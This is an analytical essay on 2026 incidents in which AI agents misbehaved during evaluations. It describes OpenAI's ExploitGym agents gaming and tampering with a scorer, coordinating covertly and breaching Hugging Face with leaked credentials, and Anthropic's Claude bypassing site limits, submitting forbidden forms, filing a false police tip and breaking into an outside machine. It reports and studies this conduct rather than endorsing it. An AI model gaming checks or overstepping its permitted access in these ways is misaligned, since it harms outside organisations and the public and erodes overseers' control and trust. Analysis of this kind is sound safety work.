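The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on July 7. Each agent had a separate workspace and a limited budget, and was told that getting the flag in any other way would count as a failure. Each task is limited. It concerns one program, the agent can only pass or fail, and the run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget.

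*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes how the agents got from this test to a real company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. By July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

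Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag they had not earned. Hundreds of agents then divided up the work of fooling the scorer or tampering with it.

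Some of the agents tried to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials for the site exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, the agents gained deep access to the company's systems and copied private data.

OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents got their flags, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The attack resembles Bostrom's story of the AI that has made its million paperclips and goes on building computers to make sure. The agents built up a large operation because they didn't think the flags they already had would count. But Bostrom's AI acts on a tiny doubt that nothing can remove, while these agents had a specific false belief that one sentence from OpenAI could have corrected.

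### Why a pass mark didn't hold the agents back

METR had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they expressed:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
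| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR didn't check these labels closely, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR warns that Sol may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. Still, 97 out of 100 would remain a large majority even if a fair number of the labels were wrong.

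As in the paperclip calculation, the ceiling on a pass-or-fail score should discourage risky plans when an agent has a good chance of passing honestly. But an agent can't pass an impossible task honestly, so cheating is worthwhile if it has any chance of working. The ceiling therefore gives no protection on impossible tasks, where most of the trouble started.

One agent that expected to pass planned to submit a calculated flag and had also prepared an experiment on the scorer. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20 percent. Other agents believed the scorer would reject them whatever they did, because the correct flag already appeared in their records. Some of them volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One that still had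 a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

A satisficer would also have had trouble with an impossible task, since no honest plan would have reached its threshold. Simon thought people lower their aspirations when they keep failing to find anything satisfactory. These agents had a fixed pass mark, and they searched more widely instead.

The agents' search also grew beyond their individual tasks. An agent trying only to pass its own task would have had no reason to sacrifice its run for the others, yet agents freely shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. METR mentions a researcher's suggestion that this came from training agents to collaborate. Whatever the cause, the group was now seeking a method that would work on every task, along with better tools and more access, a project with no obvious end.

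The limits on each agent's budget didn't contain the project either. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. A deadline that ends one agent's run does little to stop the work if another agent can take it over.

### Chance and direction

Chance helped decide which agents found the message board, but their behavior afterward was very consistent. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. The harmful step was therefore directed, more like bias than like the scattered errors in the hot mess experiments. A majority vote among these agents would have approved the attack.

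OpenAI replaced the shared software store on July 6, which erased an earlier set of messages, but new agents had built another message board by July 8. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behavior to May and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. METR quotes one that admitted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another kept its access to Hugging Face but decided not to delete or restart any servers. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR found three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening to a human, but none that tried.

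Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true, because the agents' task was to break into one program through one flaw, but they pursued a passing score, which was only a proxy for that task.

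### What stopped the attack

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects an outside process cut them off. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The narrow goal probably also reduced the damage. Agents trying to understand a scorer had no reason to wreck Hugging Face or demand a ransom. Activity fell partly because the attack was revealing nothing useful, and one leading coordinator seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no connection to ExploitGym. An attacker seeking money or lasting control would have had plenty of reasons to continue. The agents didn't stop cheating, though. By July 13 some had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own software store and had obtained administrator credentials.

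Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to Axios, the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

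California sued OpenAI on November 16. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order secure testing and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

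No court has ruled on these claims. If California is right, OpenAI should have relied on the test environment to limit the damage, however small each agent's task was. California also states in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The reports make it hard to dismiss the July incident as a freak event, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tests that went well.

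### Claude on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude, most of them during internal evaluations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the cases in the report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

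The tasks were much less demanding than ExploitGym. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes these cases, among others:

| What Claude was doing | What it did | How it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running a calculation with a university's online tool | Used a flaw in the website to run the calculation on the server | Worked around an error |
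| Filling in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form | Lost access to the practice copy |
| Filling in a form, with orders to stop before submitting | Submitted it several times | Expected another confirmation page |
| Finding a state agency's data for a researcher | Queried the database without paying the fee | Worked around a charge |
| Inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages | Sent the police a false tip | Had no instruction against submitting forms |

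In most of these cases, Claude seems to have been trying to finish the task, not to get the best possible score. It broke into the university's website, for example, to finish an ordinary calculation. A satisficer whose threshold is a finished calculation could do the same, because breaking in is one of the plans that would meet that threshold.

The cases differ more in whether the harmful step was aimed at a result. Running commands on the university's server took several deliberate steps toward one, whereas submitting a form too early because the agent expected another page was an ordinary mistake. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations.

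On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a false tip in the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That seems plausible, since its job was to make up examples, but a detective reading the tip would have had no way to know this.

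The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable". According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic stopped the automated testing only when it discovered the tip. An adjustable penalty for side effects, like the one Overman and Bayati propose, couldn't have corrected Claude before then, because it depends on someone observing each violation.

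Other organizations' defenses also limited the damage in other cases. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, but all were incomplete and the department didn't process them. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security exercises. That assessment seems fair for the cases Anthropic found, but the impact was small largely because of a spam filter and missing information in the applications. Anthropic warns that similar errors could do more harm as agents become more capable.

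In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. It also built tools to detect and block such behavior, which stopped every reported case in tests. Stopping those cases is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew about them, and it shows little about how the tools would handle new ones.

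### Modest tasks or impossible ones

The simplest reading of these incidents is that modest tasks are unsafe. Each task had a clear end, but the agents still broke into companies, submitted government forms and sent the police a false tip. They did not need a general drive toward power to do this, because instrumental convergence can operate on a small scale. Login credentials help an agent pass a test, just as staying switched on helps it fetch coffee.

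A rival reading is that the written tasks were limited, but pressure to score well gave the agents an open-ended goal, which was to pass by any available means. The ExploitGym agents had to reach a pass mark that was often unreachable, and they kept looking for new ways to reach it until something stopped them. If training also rewards a model for getting around obstacles, the model may learn to treat a restriction as another obstacle to get around.

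In September, Anthropic attributed several attacks partly to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. But SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a case in which the model first tried to give up. During a security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible. It tried to exit eight times and couldn't. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organization, apparently took it for part of the exercise, and broke into it. Letting the model quit would probably have prevented this attack.

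Scoring pressure doesn't explain the police tip nearly as well. Claude had met no obstacle, and it could have chosen many harmless examples. The tip looks more like the broken vase, a side effect that the instructions didn't rule out. The forms that Haiku submitted too early can also be explained without scoring pressure. So modest tasks can lead to harm without such pressure, but the only large, sustained attack in these two sets of incidents came from agents that had strong reasons to think they couldn't pass honestly.

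Both readings rest on cases that came to light because something went wrong. If "tens of thousands" of ExploitGym agents means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 percent of them. Assuming OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents would have had impossible tasks, so most of those agents never joined the board. They may have given up, cheated alone or not found it. This is only mildly reassuring, because one agent was enough to start the board, and nearly all the agents on it when the attack began took part.

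Developers could test the rival explanation by giving agents the same impossible tasks, but with full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. An honest plan would then have a good chance of earning the maximum score, which would give agents a reason not to gamble. If the workarounds mostly disappeared, scoring pressure was probably the main cause. But the scorer would need to know which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym's developers have only an estimate. A scorer without that knowledge could give full marks to an agent that gave up on a task that was merely hard.
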